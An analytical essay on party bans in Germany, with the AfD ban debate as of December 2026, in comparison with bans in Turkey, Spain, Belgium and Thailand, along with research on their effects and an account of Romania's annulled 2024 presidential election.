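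The Communist case is hard for militant democrats to justify. The government applied for the ban in the same month of 1951, but the court did not rule until August 1956. By then the party's share of the vote had fallen from 5.7 per cent in 1949 to 2.2 per cent in 1953, and it had lost all its seats in the Bundestag. The judges held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. However, they required an "actively militant, aggressive attitude" towards the existing order, not just hostile beliefs. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Banning political parties* still lists that requirement among the conditions for a ban.

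Prosecutors then pursued individual Communists and people who had worked with them. By the usual estimates, they investigated more than 100,000 people between 1951 and 1968, and courts convicted 6,000 to 7,000. Some defendants had only arranged summer holidays in East Germany for West German children. Prosecutors also charged people with supporting the party while it was still legal, until the Constitutional Court stopped them in 1961. Parliament softened the law in 1968, and the government let a new Communist party form the same year.

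Supporters of that ban argued that the party took direction from East Berlin, where its allies had already abolished free elections. The danger from East Germany was real, but the party's 600,000 remaining voters were not going to bring about a dictatorship. The ban was clearly a mistake, and the prosecutions made it worse, because the criminal law attached to the ban applied to far more people than the party's leaders.

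### Two attempts to ban the NPD

In 2001 the federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat all applied to ban the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. The case failed because of informants. Intelligence services had recruited about 30 of the roughly 200 people on the party's national and state executive committees, and the applicants had quoted a long-serving informant's antisemitic writings as proof of what the party believed. The judges could not tell how much of the evidence came from the party and how much from people paid by the state. Informants in a party's leadership may also tell the government how the party plans to defend itself. In March 2003 three of the seven judges voted to stop the case. The other four wanted to continue, but that required six votes, so the case ended without a ruling on the party's aims.

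The Bundesrat tried again in 2013. According to Theil's *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (2017), this application got past the first stage because the court had received assurances that the informants were no longer operating. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) describe freedom from state interference and a fair trial as indispensable in such proceedings, and call a ban the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one".

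The NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017). That idea denies equal dignity to everyone outside the ethnic group, including citizens. The judges also found that the party worked systematically towards its goal, but they unanimously refused to ban it because nothing suggested that it could succeed. The NPD had never won a seat in the Bundestag, and in 2016 it had lost its last seats in a state parliament.

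The court openly departed from its Communist Party judgment. Since 2017, an applicant for a ban has had to produce specific and weighty indications that make the party's success appear at least possible, whether through elections or by intimidating people out of politics. The applicant does not have to show that success is likely. *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* argues that the German threshold is still lower than the one the European Court of Human Rights applies.

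The judges found that the NPD wanted to abolish the constitutional order, but left it free to campaign and collect public money. Christoph Heubner of the International Auschwitz Committee called the ruling "a tragic day for robust democracy" in IAC's *NPD prohibition procedure* (2017). His objection is understandable, but the new requirement directly addresses the error of 1956. The police could still use ordinary criminal law against NPD members who threatened people, as Greek prosecutors later did against Golden Dawn.

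### Too small to ban, then too large

Under the 2017 test, the court will refuse to ban an antidemocratic party while it is small. But by the time the party is large enough to succeed, a ban overrides the choice of millions of voters, and the party may already have a share of power.

The law leaves a gap between the two. Success only has to appear possible, so a party with a tenth of the vote might qualify for a ban, and the Socialist Reich Party probably would have in 1951. But it is hard to know when a party is in that gap. The Reich Party's leaders had been Nazis in public for years. The AfD started in 2013 as a party of economists who opposed the euro, and when it entered the Bundestag in 2017 with 12.6 per cent of the vote, its radicals and conservatives were still fighting for control of it. An application to ban it then would have rested on little evidence, and by the time more had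 accumulated, the party was much bigger.

Parliament responded to the NPD judgment by creating a milder sanction. Since July 2017, Article 21 has allowed the court to exclude a party from state funding if its aims or its supporters' behaviour are directed against the free democratic basic order, whether or not the party could succeed. The court first used this power in January 2024, when it excluded Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), as the NPD had renamed itself, for six years. The party also lost tax relief on donations. This was the main practical loss, because for some years the party had won too few votes to qualify for the direct subsidy.

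Withdrawing a party's public funding excludes people less than a ban does, because supporters can still vote for the party. The six-year limit works as a sunset clause. The measure also avoids part of Kouroutakis's objection that such laws target a single opponent. German legislators certainly had the NPD in mind, but they wrote a general rule and left judges to apply it, with the same six votes required as for a ban. However, the measure may not stop a party. Golden Dawn came third in Greece after losing its subsidy, and a party with many members and rich donors can manage without public money.

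### The AfD in December 2026

The Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, Germany's domestic intelligence agency, classifies organisations by how extremist it believes they are. The label affects which surveillance methods the agency may use but does not remove any of a party's rights. The agency listed the AfD as a suspected extremist organisation in 2021, and administrative courts in Cologne (2022) and Münster (2024) upheld the decision. The Münster judges saw grounds to suspect that a decisive part of the party wanted to give citizens from immigrant families an inferior legal status. Such an aim would resemble the ethnic idea of the nation that had counted against the NPD.

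In May 2025 the agency raised the AfD's classification to confirmed right-wing extremist. The party sued, and within a week the agency suspended the new label until the court could review it. In February 2026 the Cologne court provisionally barred the agency from using the label. The judges still saw strong grounds for suspicion, but after a preliminary examination they did not find that unconstitutional aims shaped the party as a whole. State agencies make their own assessments, and the one in Saxony-Anhalt has classed the AfD's branch there as confirmed extremist since 2023.

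Lawyers outside government have gone further. Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026) reports that in June a group of experts concluded that an application to ban the AfD had good prospects, after analysing its basic programme, election manifestos, parliamentary motions and officials' statements. Nichau (2026), in *unerwartet*, attributes the opinion to the GFF, the Society for Civil Rights, which brings test cases on fundamental rights. In August at least 1,051 jurists signed an open letter calling for an application without delay, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). They argued that the party's policies violate the constitutional principles of human dignity and democracy.

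The public is less convinced. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports a poll of 1,000 adults at the end of May in which 47 per cent opposed a ban, 38 per cent supported one and 15 per cent were undecided. The poll predates the experts' opinion, the jurists' letter and the election in Saxony-Anhalt, so public opinion may have changed since.

The AfD won close to 44 per cent in that election on 6 September (Cook, *Germany's Far-Right AfD Narrowly Loses Key Vote To Run State*, 2026). It took 39 of 83 seats, three short of an absolute majority (RTL Lëtzebuerg, *Eng Stëmm ze wéineg*, 2026). In October an AfD deputy became president of the state parliament, a first for the party, and *SPD-Forderung an Innenministerkonferenz* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that he had votes from other parties. On 8 December the AfD's candidate for premier, Ulrich Siegmund, got 41 votes in the first round, one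 too few. *Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (Stuttgarter Zeitung, 2026) attributes two of those votes to deputies from another party. He won the second round with 44 votes (ZDFheute, *AfD-Politiker Siegmund im zweiten Wahlgang zum Ministerpräsidenten von Sachsen-Anhalt gewählt*, 2026). The Christian Democrat took 25 and the Left party's candidate nine, with five abstentions.

The ballot was secret, but on those figures at least five deputies from other parties voted for Siegmund. The other parties could have stopped him without a court ruling, since their 44 seats were enough to elect somebody else, but the Christian Democrats have a standing resolution against working with the Left.

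Federal politicians have not agreed on a response. In September, Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democrat premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed that the federal government and the states examine the evidence together without prejudging the outcome, and consider remedies short of a ban. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, also a Christian Democrat, remains sceptical of a full ban. The state interior ministers ended their conference in Hamburg in early December without a joint decision (Knauth, *Hamburg*, 2026), though their chair, the Social Democrat Andy Grote, thinks the party's radicalisation makes an examination necessary. *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026) reports that another premier wants a joint working group, and the state premiers are due to meet on 10 December. The AfD's co-leader, Alice Weidel, expects an application for a ban in 2027 (Stuttgarter Zeitung,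 *„Sie werden es probieren*, 2026).

### Whether to apply now

Supporters of an immediate application can argue, as nobody could about the NPD, that the party plainly could achieve its aims. The AfD leads a state government and came second in the last federal election. Proceedings are also slow. The second NPD case took more than three years and the Communist case nearly five, so an application filed in 2027 might not be decided before the next federal election, due in early 2029. If politicians wait until the AfD enters the federal government, it will help control two of the three bodies that can apply.

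They can add that an application only asks the court to decide, and that the court will reject it if the party is innocent. Politicians who refuse to apply are deciding the question themselves without hearing the evidence, although the constitution gives that decision to judges.

That last point is weaker than it sounds, because even a failed application has drawbacks. Boris Rhein, the Christian Democrat premier of Hesse, warns that proceedings could last several years and come to nothing. His Bavarian counterpart, Markus Söder, fears making the party a martyr. During the case the AfD could tell voters that its rivals were trying to remove it, and if the application failed, it could claim that the court had approved everything the judges did not condemn. The legal scholar Frauke Rostalski objects that migration, the economy and public safety, the issues that brought the AfD its voters, would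 remain after a ban.

The best argument against applying for a ban now is that the evidence may be too weak. To ban the whole party, the applicants must show that its basic tendency is unconstitutional, and in February the Cologne judges were not persuaded on a point very close to this. The applicants would also have to show that the party works towards unconstitutional aims deliberately and systematically. The Cologne ruling was provisional, and the Constitutional Court would hear more evidence, including whatever the experts collected in June. Still, it would be rash to seek the state's strongest measure against a party on the basis of a claim that a lower court has just found insufficiently supported.

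Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and Boris Pistorius, the Social Democrat defence minister, suggest asking the court to ban only the AfD's ethnic-nationalist part, concentrating on its branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. The law allows a ban on an organisationally independent part of a party, and the evidence against these branches is stronger. But the AfD is also most popular in these states. In Saxony-Anhalt, a ban would remove 39 of the 83 deputies in a parliament elected three months ago.

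### How a ban would fare on the four tests

A ban would do the most harm by excluding voters. The AfD had ten million voters in 2025, about seventeen times as many as the Communists had in 1953, and a ban would cancel its 152 seats in the Bundestag. But the party is itself accused of seeking to exclude people. If it intends to make citizens from immigrant families second-class, leaving it alone puts their equal participation at risk, which is Kirshner's point that inaction has victims too. Under his rule, the state would still have to wait until the party had acted against those citizens. A state government's decisions on schools, policing and naturalisation will now provide evidence of what the party does in office.

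Article 21 protects well against error. The court must see evidence free of state interference, six judges must agree, and since 2017 they must also find the threat serious. A hasty application is riskier, so Wüst's joint examination is a better next step than filing immediately. The examination would take time, but Saxony-Anhalt's government cannot abolish elections on its own, because federal law overrides state law and the federal government can compel a state to meet its constitutional duties. If the examination finds enough evidence about the party as a whole, the case for applying will be strong, and the number of AfD voters will not be a good reason to refuse.

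Nobody can measure the backlash to a ban in advance. The 1952 ban produced little backlash, but the banned party had a few hundred thousand voters and no national standing. The May poll shows that a ban would start without majority support, but not what AfD voters would do if their party disappeared. Some would presumably not vote, and others would look for a new party, which the authorities would then have to examine as a possible substitute. Cutting off state funding carries less of this risk and takes away no one's vote, so it deserves serious consideration in the examination.

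Misuse of Article 21 depends on who controls the institutions around it. An AfD-led Saxony-Anhalt will have four of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat and authority over the state's own intelligence service. Clasmann (2026), in *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum*, reports that an AfD interior minister could sit with the other states' ministers by spring. Such a minister could learn which informants the state runs inside the party, just as the other governments have to withdraw their own informants from the party's leadership and prepare a case. The AfD still could not ban a rival without the Constitutional Court's agreement. In December 2024 the Bundestag and Bundesrat wrote the court's size and its judges' twelve-year terms into the Basic Law, so that no simple majority could change them. The rule that judges must be elected by a two-thirds majority remained in ordinary law, so a future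 governing majority could repeal it.

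## Banned parties in Turkey, Spain, Belgium and Thailand

West Germany never banned a party as popular as the AfD, so its history is a poor guide to how the AfD's ten million voters would react to a ban. Courts elsewhere have acted against much larger parties than those the German court dissolved in the 1950s. Turkish and Thai judges closed parties that had recently led a government or won an election. Spanish judges banned the political wing of a terrorist group, and Belgian judges convicted the associations behind a far-right party, which then renamed itself. All four movements continued under new names, but not all of them became stronger.

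### Turkey

Necmettin Erbakan's Welfare Party (Refah) was an Islamist party in Turkey, where the constitution requires a secular state. It won 17 per cent of the vote in 1991 and 22 per cent in 1995, when it became the largest party in parliament. Erbakan became prime minister in a coalition in June 1996, and a year later the army pressed him into resigning. By then the chief prosecutor had applied to the Constitutional Court to dissolve Refah. In January 1998 the court struck down a law that let it act against such a party only if the party had refused to expel members with criminal convictions. A week later it dissolved Refah and barred Erbakan and other leading members from party politics for five years.

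Erbakan appealed to the European Court of Human Rights, where a first panel upheld the ban in 2001 by four votes to three. The dissenting judges noted that Refah was the fifteenth party the Turkish court had dissolved (opinion reproduced on Lexploria). The Grand Chamber, the court's highest panel, upheld the ban unanimously in *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), which still sets the European standard.

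Under that standard, a party may campaign to change the law or even the constitution, as long as it uses legal and democratic means and the change itself is compatible with basic democratic principles. When a state dissolves a party as a danger to democracy, the judges ask whether there is plausible evidence that the danger is sufficiently imminent, whether the party as a whole is responsible for what its leaders and members said and did, and whether those words and acts give a clear picture of a society that would not be democratic. Even if the answers support a ban, the sanction must be proportionate. A state need not wait until the party has taken power and begun to carry out its plans, which addresses Loewenstein's complaint that democracies act too late.

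The judges thought the danger imminent because support for Refah was growing. It had taken about 35 per cent in local elections in November 1996, and a poll had forecast 67 per cent in a general election four years later. One judge, Anatoly Kovler, agreed with the result but objected to the use of polls. As for the party's aims, Erbakan had proposed in two speeches in 1993 that citizens should choose which legal system to live under, and several deputies had called for sharia. Refah had not used violence, but some of its politicians had talked of bloodshed, and its leaders had been slow to disown them.

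Refah's lawyers argued that the party had spent a year in government without proposing any law of this kind. The judges replied that it was unrealistic to expect such proposals from a party in a coalition. This reply is the weakest part of the judgment, because if moderate conduct in a coalition proves nothing, a party accused over its speeches has almost no way to show that it has changed.

The judges also considered the ban proportionate because only five deputies lost their seats and the other 152 kept theirs. Most of those 152 joined a new party, Virtue, which won 15 per cent of the vote in 1999 and was closed by the Constitutional Court in 2001. The movement then split. In the 2002 election, Erbakan's loyalists won 2.5 per cent, while the Justice and Development Party (AKP), founded by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and other younger politicians, dropped the talk of religious law and won 34 per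 cent.

Defenders of the ban can fairly say that it taught these younger politicians to moderate their programme, and in its first years the AKP passed reforms meant to qualify Turkey for the European Union. The ban probably explains less of the AKP's victory. A banking crisis in 2001 had discredited the governing parties, which all fell below the 10 per cent of the vote needed to enter parliament. The AKP therefore took almost two thirds of the seats with a third of the vote.

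In 2008 the chief prosecutor tried to close the AKP as well, less than a year after it had won 47 per cent of the vote. Verfassungsblog's *Why Party Bans Often Don’t Work* (2024) recounts how six of the eleven judges voted to dissolve the party and bar 71 of its leading members, including Erdoğan, from politics for five years. Seven votes were needed, so the court cut the party's state funding instead. Erdoğan has since jailed opponents and brought the courts and most of the media under his influence. A ban might not have prevented this, because the party's voters had already followed the movement from one party to the next. It would also have removed a government that nearly half the voters had chosen, for reasons that had little to do with what it did later. The prosecutor's case was about religion, and in particular about letting women wear headscarves at university.

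The power to close parties outlasted the secular establishment that had used it. In 2010 the AKP proposed to make closures harder, but the clause fell three votes short in parliament. Other reforms passed that year enlarged the Constitutional Court, with the president choosing most of its members. In 2021 a chief prosecutor appointed by Erdoğan applied to close the Peoples' Democratic Party (HDP), a pro-Kurdish party that had won 12 per cent of the vote in 2018. He alleged ties to the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, which the party denied. The case harmed the party even without a verdict. In January 2023 the court froze its state funding for two months, and in the May election it ran under the name of a smaller ally to avoid the risk of closure in mid-campaign. The ally won 9 per cent.

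Earlier closures had not stopped Kurdish parties from gaining support. The main one won about 4 per cent of the vote in 1995, and after two more closures its successor won 13 per cent in June 2015, partly by appealing to left-wing Turks. The Constitutional Court still sometimes rules in the movement's favour. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court finds rights violation* (2026) reports that in July the court ruled against a ban, imposed six years earlier, on all demonstrations in one province during an HDP protest campaign.

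Rulers with compliant courts may not need to close opposition parties. In 2026 a Turkish court annulled a congress of the CHP, the main opposition party, which had beaten the AKP in the 2024 local elections. Haşim Kılıç, who presided over the Constitutional Court in 2008 and voted against closing the AKP, called the ruling far worse than a closure, according to Cumhuriyet's *Eski AYM Başkanı Haşim Kılıç'tan ‘mutlak butlan’ yorumu* (2026).

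### Spain

Batasuna was the political wing of ETA, which killed more than 800 people in its campaign for an independent Basque state. The party and its predecessors usually won 10 to 18 per cent of the vote in Basque regional elections, and they won 10 per cent in 2001, after ETA had broken a ceasefire. In 2002 the Spanish parliament passed a law allowing judges to dissolve parties that persistently support terrorism. When Batasuna refused to condemn an ETA bombing that August, parliament asked the government to apply for a ban, and the Supreme Court granted it unanimously in March 2003.

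In *Herri Batasuna and Batasuna v. Spain* (2009), the European Court applied the Refah standard and found no violation. It treated the party's silence about ETA's attacks as part of a pattern of support. Agence Europe (2009) summarised the ruling as holding that freedom of expression does not extend to promoting violence. In 2013 the court also upheld a ban on a second Basque party for its political and financial cooperation with Batasuna, according to Law and Pluralism's *Eusko Abertzale Ekintza*. That case is more troubling, because a party's partners are weaker evidence of its intentions than its own conduct.

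Of the four countries, Spain had by far the best reason to ban a party. Voters in Basque towns could not choose freely while ETA was murdering councillors from rival parties, so the ban meets even Kirshner's condition that the state act only against people already interfering with others' participation. But the ban still excluded voters. In the Basque election of 2009, about 100,000 people cast spoiled ballots, as Batasuna's leaders had asked them to. The Socialists and the conservative People's Party won 38 of the 75 seats, and the Socialists formed the first Basque government not led by nationalists since the region regained its autonomy. A party with Batasuna's usual support would almost certainly have denied them that majority.

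The movement returned in 2011 with a new party, Sortu, whose rules rejected ETA's violence. That May, the Constitutional Court voted six to five to let candidates from the movement stand as part of a coalition called Bildu, which took about a quarter of the Basque vote. In October ETA announced that it had given up violence for good, and in 2018 it disbanded. Bildu's successor won 32 per cent of the vote in the 2024 regional election.

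On these figures, the party's support more than tripled after the ban. But Bildu included parties that had always opposed ETA, and many voters were probably rewarding the movement for leaving violence behind. *Party bans, deterrence or backlash?* (Arenas Jal, 2021) separates the effect of the ban from other causes by comparing Basque municipalities. The courts kept Batasuna out of local elections in all of them in 2003, but only in some in 2007. When the movement became legal again in 2011, it did worse where the ban had lasted longer. Most of the loss had appeared by 2007, as a drop in the number of supporters who cast a spoiled ballot at the party's request. Arenas Jal thinks that some of those who did not spoil their ballots got to know new parties and stayed with them. The courts did not choose the municipalities at random, but this is still the best evidence from any of the four countries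 that a ban can reduce a party's vote.

It is harder to say whether the ban helped end the violence, because police in Spain and France were also steadily arresting ETA's leaders and many Basques who wanted independence had lost patience with the killing. In December 2006, more than three years into the ban, ETA bombed Madrid airport during a ceasefire and killed two people. Even so, the ban gave Batasuna's politicians a strong motive to break with ETA, because rejecting its violence was their only way back to the ballot. A party banned for supporting violence can have that option, but Refah's leaders did not, because their party was banned for its goals.

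### Belgium

Belgium never formally banned Vlaams Blok, a far-right party that wanted independence for Flanders and had not used or backed violence. In April 2004, judges in Ghent convicted three associations linked to the party of breaking the law against racism, in a case brought by a public anti-racism centre and a human rights group. Seven weeks later the party won 24 per cent of the vote in the election for the Flemish parliament, up from 15 per cent in 1999. Belgium's highest court upheld the verdict that November. The ruling threatened the party's public funding and access to broadcasting, so its leaders dissolved it within a week and founded Vlaams Belang with largely the same people.

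Vlaams Belang, the successor party, won 15 per cent of the vote in 2009 and 6 per cent in 2014, then recovered to 18 per cent in 2019 and 23 per cent in 2024. Competition from the N-VA, a conservative party that also favours Flemish independence, explains both the fall and the recovery better than the conviction does. The N-VA attracted the far right's voters while it was in opposition and lost many of them after it had governed. The conviction did little to reduce support for the far right, but the other parties' agreement not to govern with Vlaams Belang has kept it out of the Flemish government.

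### Thailand

Thai judges have dissolved several parties, most of them popular with voters and disliked by the army and the royalist establishment. The table shows each party's share of the party vote.

| Party | Last result | Dissolved | Ground | Successor's next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai Rak Thai | 61% (2005) | May 2007 | Paying small parties to stand in an election | People's Power, about 40% (2007) |
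| People's Power | about 40% (2007) | December 2008 | Vote-buying by a party executive | Pheu Thai, 48% (2011) |
| Future Forward | 18% (2019) | February 2020 | An illegal loan from its leader | Move Forward, 38% (2023) |
| Move Forward | 38% (2023) | August 2024 | Campaigning to amend the royal-insult law | People's Party, about 30% (2026) |

None of these judgments was based on violence. The generals who overthrew Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006 appointed the tribunal that dissolved his party, Thai Rak Thai. The Constitutional Court decided the other three cases. It mostly applied rules on money and elections, which sound neutral and let a court remove a party without anyone having to argue that it threatens democracy.

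Article 112 of Thailand's criminal code punishes insults to the king and his closest family with three to 15 years in prison. FIDH's *The unsayable* (2026) reports that since 2024 courts have refused bail to more than 90 per cent of defendants charged under it. The Move Forward party had promised to soften the law, and 44 of its MPs had signed a bill to do so. The Constitutional Court treated this as an attempt to overthrow the democratic system of government with the king as head of state, which the constitution protects. It dissolved the party and barred its executives from politics for ten years. By the standard Rijpkema proposes, this was plainly an error, because voters could have reversed a milder insult law at the next election.

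All 143 remaining MPs joined the new People's Party within days (Tomas, 2024, *143 Move Forward Party MPs Move to Newly Formed People's Party*). In the election of February 2026 the party fell from 151 seats to about 120 and finished behind the conservative Bhumjaithai party. A border conflict with Cambodia had raised support for nationalist parties, so nobody can tell how much of the loss was due to the dissolution, or whether this fourth dissolution worked better than the first three.

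The case continued after the party was banned. BSS's *Thai opposition leader goes on trial over royal insult law* (2026) reports that the People's Party leader and nine other sitting MPs were among those who went on trial in June over the same bill. A conviction could bar them from office for life. *Courts against reform* (2026), on the campaign blog Political Prisoners in Thailand, reports that the prosecution's first witness acknowledged at an August hearing that no law makes it an offence to propose legislation. In November the Thai outlet Spring News (2026) reported that the Supreme Court expects to finish hearing evidence by March 2027.

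### Comparative research

Angela Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa have compiled the fullest list of European party bans. Bourne reports on Verfassungsblog that 20 of the 37 democracies they studied banned more than 50 parties in total between 1945 and 2015, including 16 in Turkey. Half of the banned parties could win at most one or two per cent of the vote, and only about a quarter were large enough to affect who governed a country or region. No established democracy on the list dissolved a party with a fifth of the national vote, so there is no direct evidence of what would follow a ban on Germany's AfD.

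*Prescribing democracy?* (Casal Bertoa and Bourne, 2017) examined how bans affected party systems in Germany, Spain and Turkey. After a ban on a party large enough to matter in elections, more voters switched parties, fewer parties shared the vote, and the competition to form a government changed. The Basque election of 2009 fits this pattern.

The broadest study of how bans affect votes is Kao and Weigand's *The After Party*, which covers 1,357 bans in 120 countries since 1900. They compared support for the banned party's wider political camp before and after each ban, and found that bans did not change that support in mature democracies but cut it by about half under autocrats. Kao and Weigand think that bans in democracies fail because voters move to similar parties and other parties adopt the banned party's language to win them over. As a result, a ban may raise the chance that the camp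 enters government. After the ban on the Socialist Reich Party, for example, the smaller and more respectable German Party gained the premiership of Lower Saxony in 1955, the only time it led a state.

A ban aims to keep a particular organisation out of power, so it may succeed even if the organisation's voters move to another party. It succeeds if that party accepts elections and equal citizenship, and fails if the new party is the old one under another name, as in Belgium.

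Prosecuting politicians is milder than banning their parties, but it can also cause a backlash. *Politicians prosecuted for their statements do not risk electoral loss* (van Spanje, 2020) examined five European prosecutions of politicians for what they had said about minorities and other groups. None of their parties lost votes afterwards, and two gained: Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom in the Netherlands and the Front National in Belgium. *Hate Speech Prosecution of Politicians* (Rekker and van Spanje, 2022) describes an experiment based on Wilders's 2016 conviction, in which reading about a guilty verdict lowered support for the legal system and democracy among people who opposed multiculturalism. The Centre for European Reform's *Political bans may be legal, but they are unlikely to save democracy* rightly notes that such politicians attack judges and elites anyway, but the experiment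 suggests that a conviction gives those attacks a wider audience.

These cases do not give a reliable estimate of what a ban does, mainly because states do not choose their targets at random. Turkish prosecutors went after Refah when it was rising, so its successors would probably have done well anyway. West Germany banned the Communists when they were already fading. Politicians who expect a furious reaction may never apply for a ban, so the cases most likely to backfire may be missing from the data. There are also too few large parties to even out such differences. Schmotz and Gerschewski describe *Is Militant Democracy Effective?*, their study of the years 1945 to 2024, as the first large statistical test of whether bans make democracies more stable.

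A court weighing a ban therefore cannot assume either that it will backfire or that it will reduce the movement's support. The danger of misuse is easier to judge because it does not depend on guessing how people would otherwise have voted. Nearly half of the bans on Bourne and Casal Bértoa's list came from states that were only partly democratic. In Thailand, judges could dissolve the country's most popular party because bodies filled by the generals controlled who sat on the court. Germany guards against this by requiring a two-thirds majority to elect constitutional judges, a rule that parliament left in ordinary law.

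## Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024

On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, in which more than nine million people had voted. It did so because intelligence agencies had reported a covert online campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist who had barely registered in the polls a month earlier. The judges cited artificial intelligence among their reasons. Unlike a party ban, which removes one choice from future ballots, the ruling cancelled votes already cast. No European court had previously annulled a national election over an online campaign.

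### From the first round to the rerun

Romanians elect their president directly, with a run-off between the top two candidates if nobody wins a majority. The president has little say over legislation but represents the country at EU and NATO summits, chairs the defence council and appoints three of the Constitutional Court's nine judges.

The court had intervened before the campaign. On 5 October it barred Diana Șoșoacă, a far-right politician who wanted Romania to leave the EU and NATO, ruling that a presidential candidate must respect the constitution and defend democracy. The electoral law contains no such condition. Bianca Selejan-Gutan, in Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), quotes a dissenting judge who objected that the court had added two subjective conditions of its own.

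When voting ended on 24 November, exit polls put the Social Democrat prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, first and Elena Lasconi, a centre-right opposition candidate, second. By the next morning Georgescu was in the lead. He was an independent who had taken part in no televised debates and had praised Vladimir Putin and Romania's wartime fascists. Ciolacu missed the run-off by 2,740 votes.

Two losing candidates asked the court to annul the result, and on 28 November it ordered a recount. Lasconi's party objected, and Romania Insider quoted one of the party's leaders as saying that some people wanted "to cling to power at any cost". Also on 28 November, President Klaus Iohannis convened the defence council, which announced that it had seen signs of cyberattacks and that TikTok had given one candidate preferential treatment. On 2 December, after a partial recount found no fraud, the court confirmed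 the first-round result without having asked to see the council's classified reports.

Iohannis declassified those reports on 4 December. The court received new complaints the next day and announced that evening that it would consider them after the run-off. On 6 December it instead met on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the whole election. Romanians abroad had already started voting in the run-off.

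Iohannis stayed on past the end of his term, then resigned in February 2025 as parliament prepared to suspend him. Georgescu tried to stand again, but the electoral bureau refused to register him on 9 March, and the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal two days later. George Simion, leader of the far-right Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR), inherited most of Georgescu's support. He easily won the first round of the rerun but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

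| Vote | Leading candidates | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2024 (annulled) | Georgescu 22.9%, Lasconi 19.2%, Ciolacu 19.1%, Simion 13.9% | 52.6% |
| 4 May 2025 | Simion 41.0%, Dan 21.0%, Antonescu 20.1%, Ponta 13.0% | 53.2% |
| 18 May 2025 (run-off) | Dan 53.6%, Simion 46.4% | 64.7% |

### The court's reasoning

The European Court of Human Rights summarised the ruling in its decision on Georgescu's complaint, *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). The Romanian judges held that voters have a right to accurate information about candidates and to protection from unlawful and disproportionate attempts to influence their vote. They thought Georgescu's campaign had violated both rights. Much of the material promoting him lacked the identifying mark that Romanian law requires on election material. The judges found that social media algorithms had promoted him aggressively, circumventing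 the electoral law and misleading voters. They also found that one candidate's opaque and manipulative use of digital technologies and AI had put the others at a clear disadvantage. Georgescu had declared that he spent nothing, which the judges considered impossible for a campaign on that scale.

The reference to AI is surprisingly vague. Neither the European Court's summary nor the one in Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025) gives an example of how anyone used AI. The domestic intelligence service and the interior ministry did not mention AI in their declassified notes on the TikTok campaign. They described recommendation algorithms, paid influencers and coordinated accounts, which all existed before language models. Nobody has shown that AI changed how people voted in this case. The case matters for AI-enabled subversion mainly because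 AI makes such campaigns cheaper to run.

The legal basis was also unusual. Romania's electoral law allows the court to annul a presidential election, at a competitor's request, if fraud changed who won or who reached the run-off. The judges had applied that test on 2 December and found no fraud. Four days later they relied instead on a constitutional clause that requires them to ensure officials follow the procedure for electing the president. That clause does not define what would justify an annulment.

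It also covers only presidential elections. The intelligence service had noticed that the Party of Young People, which supported Georgescu, was heavily promoted on TikTok in the same two weeks. The party won about 6 per cent of the vote in the parliamentary election of 1 December, and its deputies kept their seats.

### What the evidence showed

The strongest evidence concerned money. In its *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), the Romanian Intelligence Service reported that a TikTok user called "bogpr" had paid $381,000 in the month before the vote to accounts that promoted Georgescu. TikTok confirmed the payments and identified the user as Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman. A South African company had also offered influencers €1,000 to share a video. Prosecutors later charged Peșchir with 265 counts of voter bribery worth $879,000, according to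 the investigative outlet VSquare. Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing, which is very hard to reconcile with these payments unless he knew nothing about them.

The evidence about fake accounts is more ambiguous. The intelligence service counted 25,000 TikTok accounts in Georgescu's network, which became very active two weeks before the vote. It reported that 797 of them were years old and had done almost nothing until 11 November. Each account had its own internet address, which the service treated as a way of hiding a common operator. This inference is weak, because thousands of genuine volunteers would also have had separate addresses. TikTok told the authorities that it had found 1,183 accounts using one campaign hashtag. It said 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu, and many of the others belonged to real people who had posted of their own accord.

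Organisers had coordinated much of this on Telegram, a messaging app, where they told followers which videos to post and how to get them past TikTok's checks. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024) notes that such political coordination is not inherently illegal. Paying influencers without disclosing it is harder to defend, because voters then mistake an advert for a personal opinion.

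The interior ministry's conclusion differed from the intelligence service's. Its *Information Note* states that it had not identified an artificial amplification campaign on TikTok up to election day. Views of Georgescu's material reached the hundreds of millions only after 25 November, when he had already won the first round and people were looking him up. TikTok's later findings fit the intelligence service's account better. BGNES's *Tik Tok admitted to a massive campaign in favour of Georgescu* reports that in December 2024 the company removed a network of 27,217 accounts that had promoted him and AUR, but the judges did not have that information when they ruled.

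The interior ministry also said that about 130 influencers had posted videos about the qualities of an ideal president under the hashtag "balance and verticality". Most did not know that the videos would help Georgescu, whose name appeared in large numbers of comments underneath. The ministry called the campaign identical to one that Russia had run in Ukraine. Two weeks after the annulment, the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced the payments for the campaign to the National Liberal Party, a centre-right party in the outgoing government (Kroet 2024, *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win*). The videos drew 2.4 million views, according to bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*.

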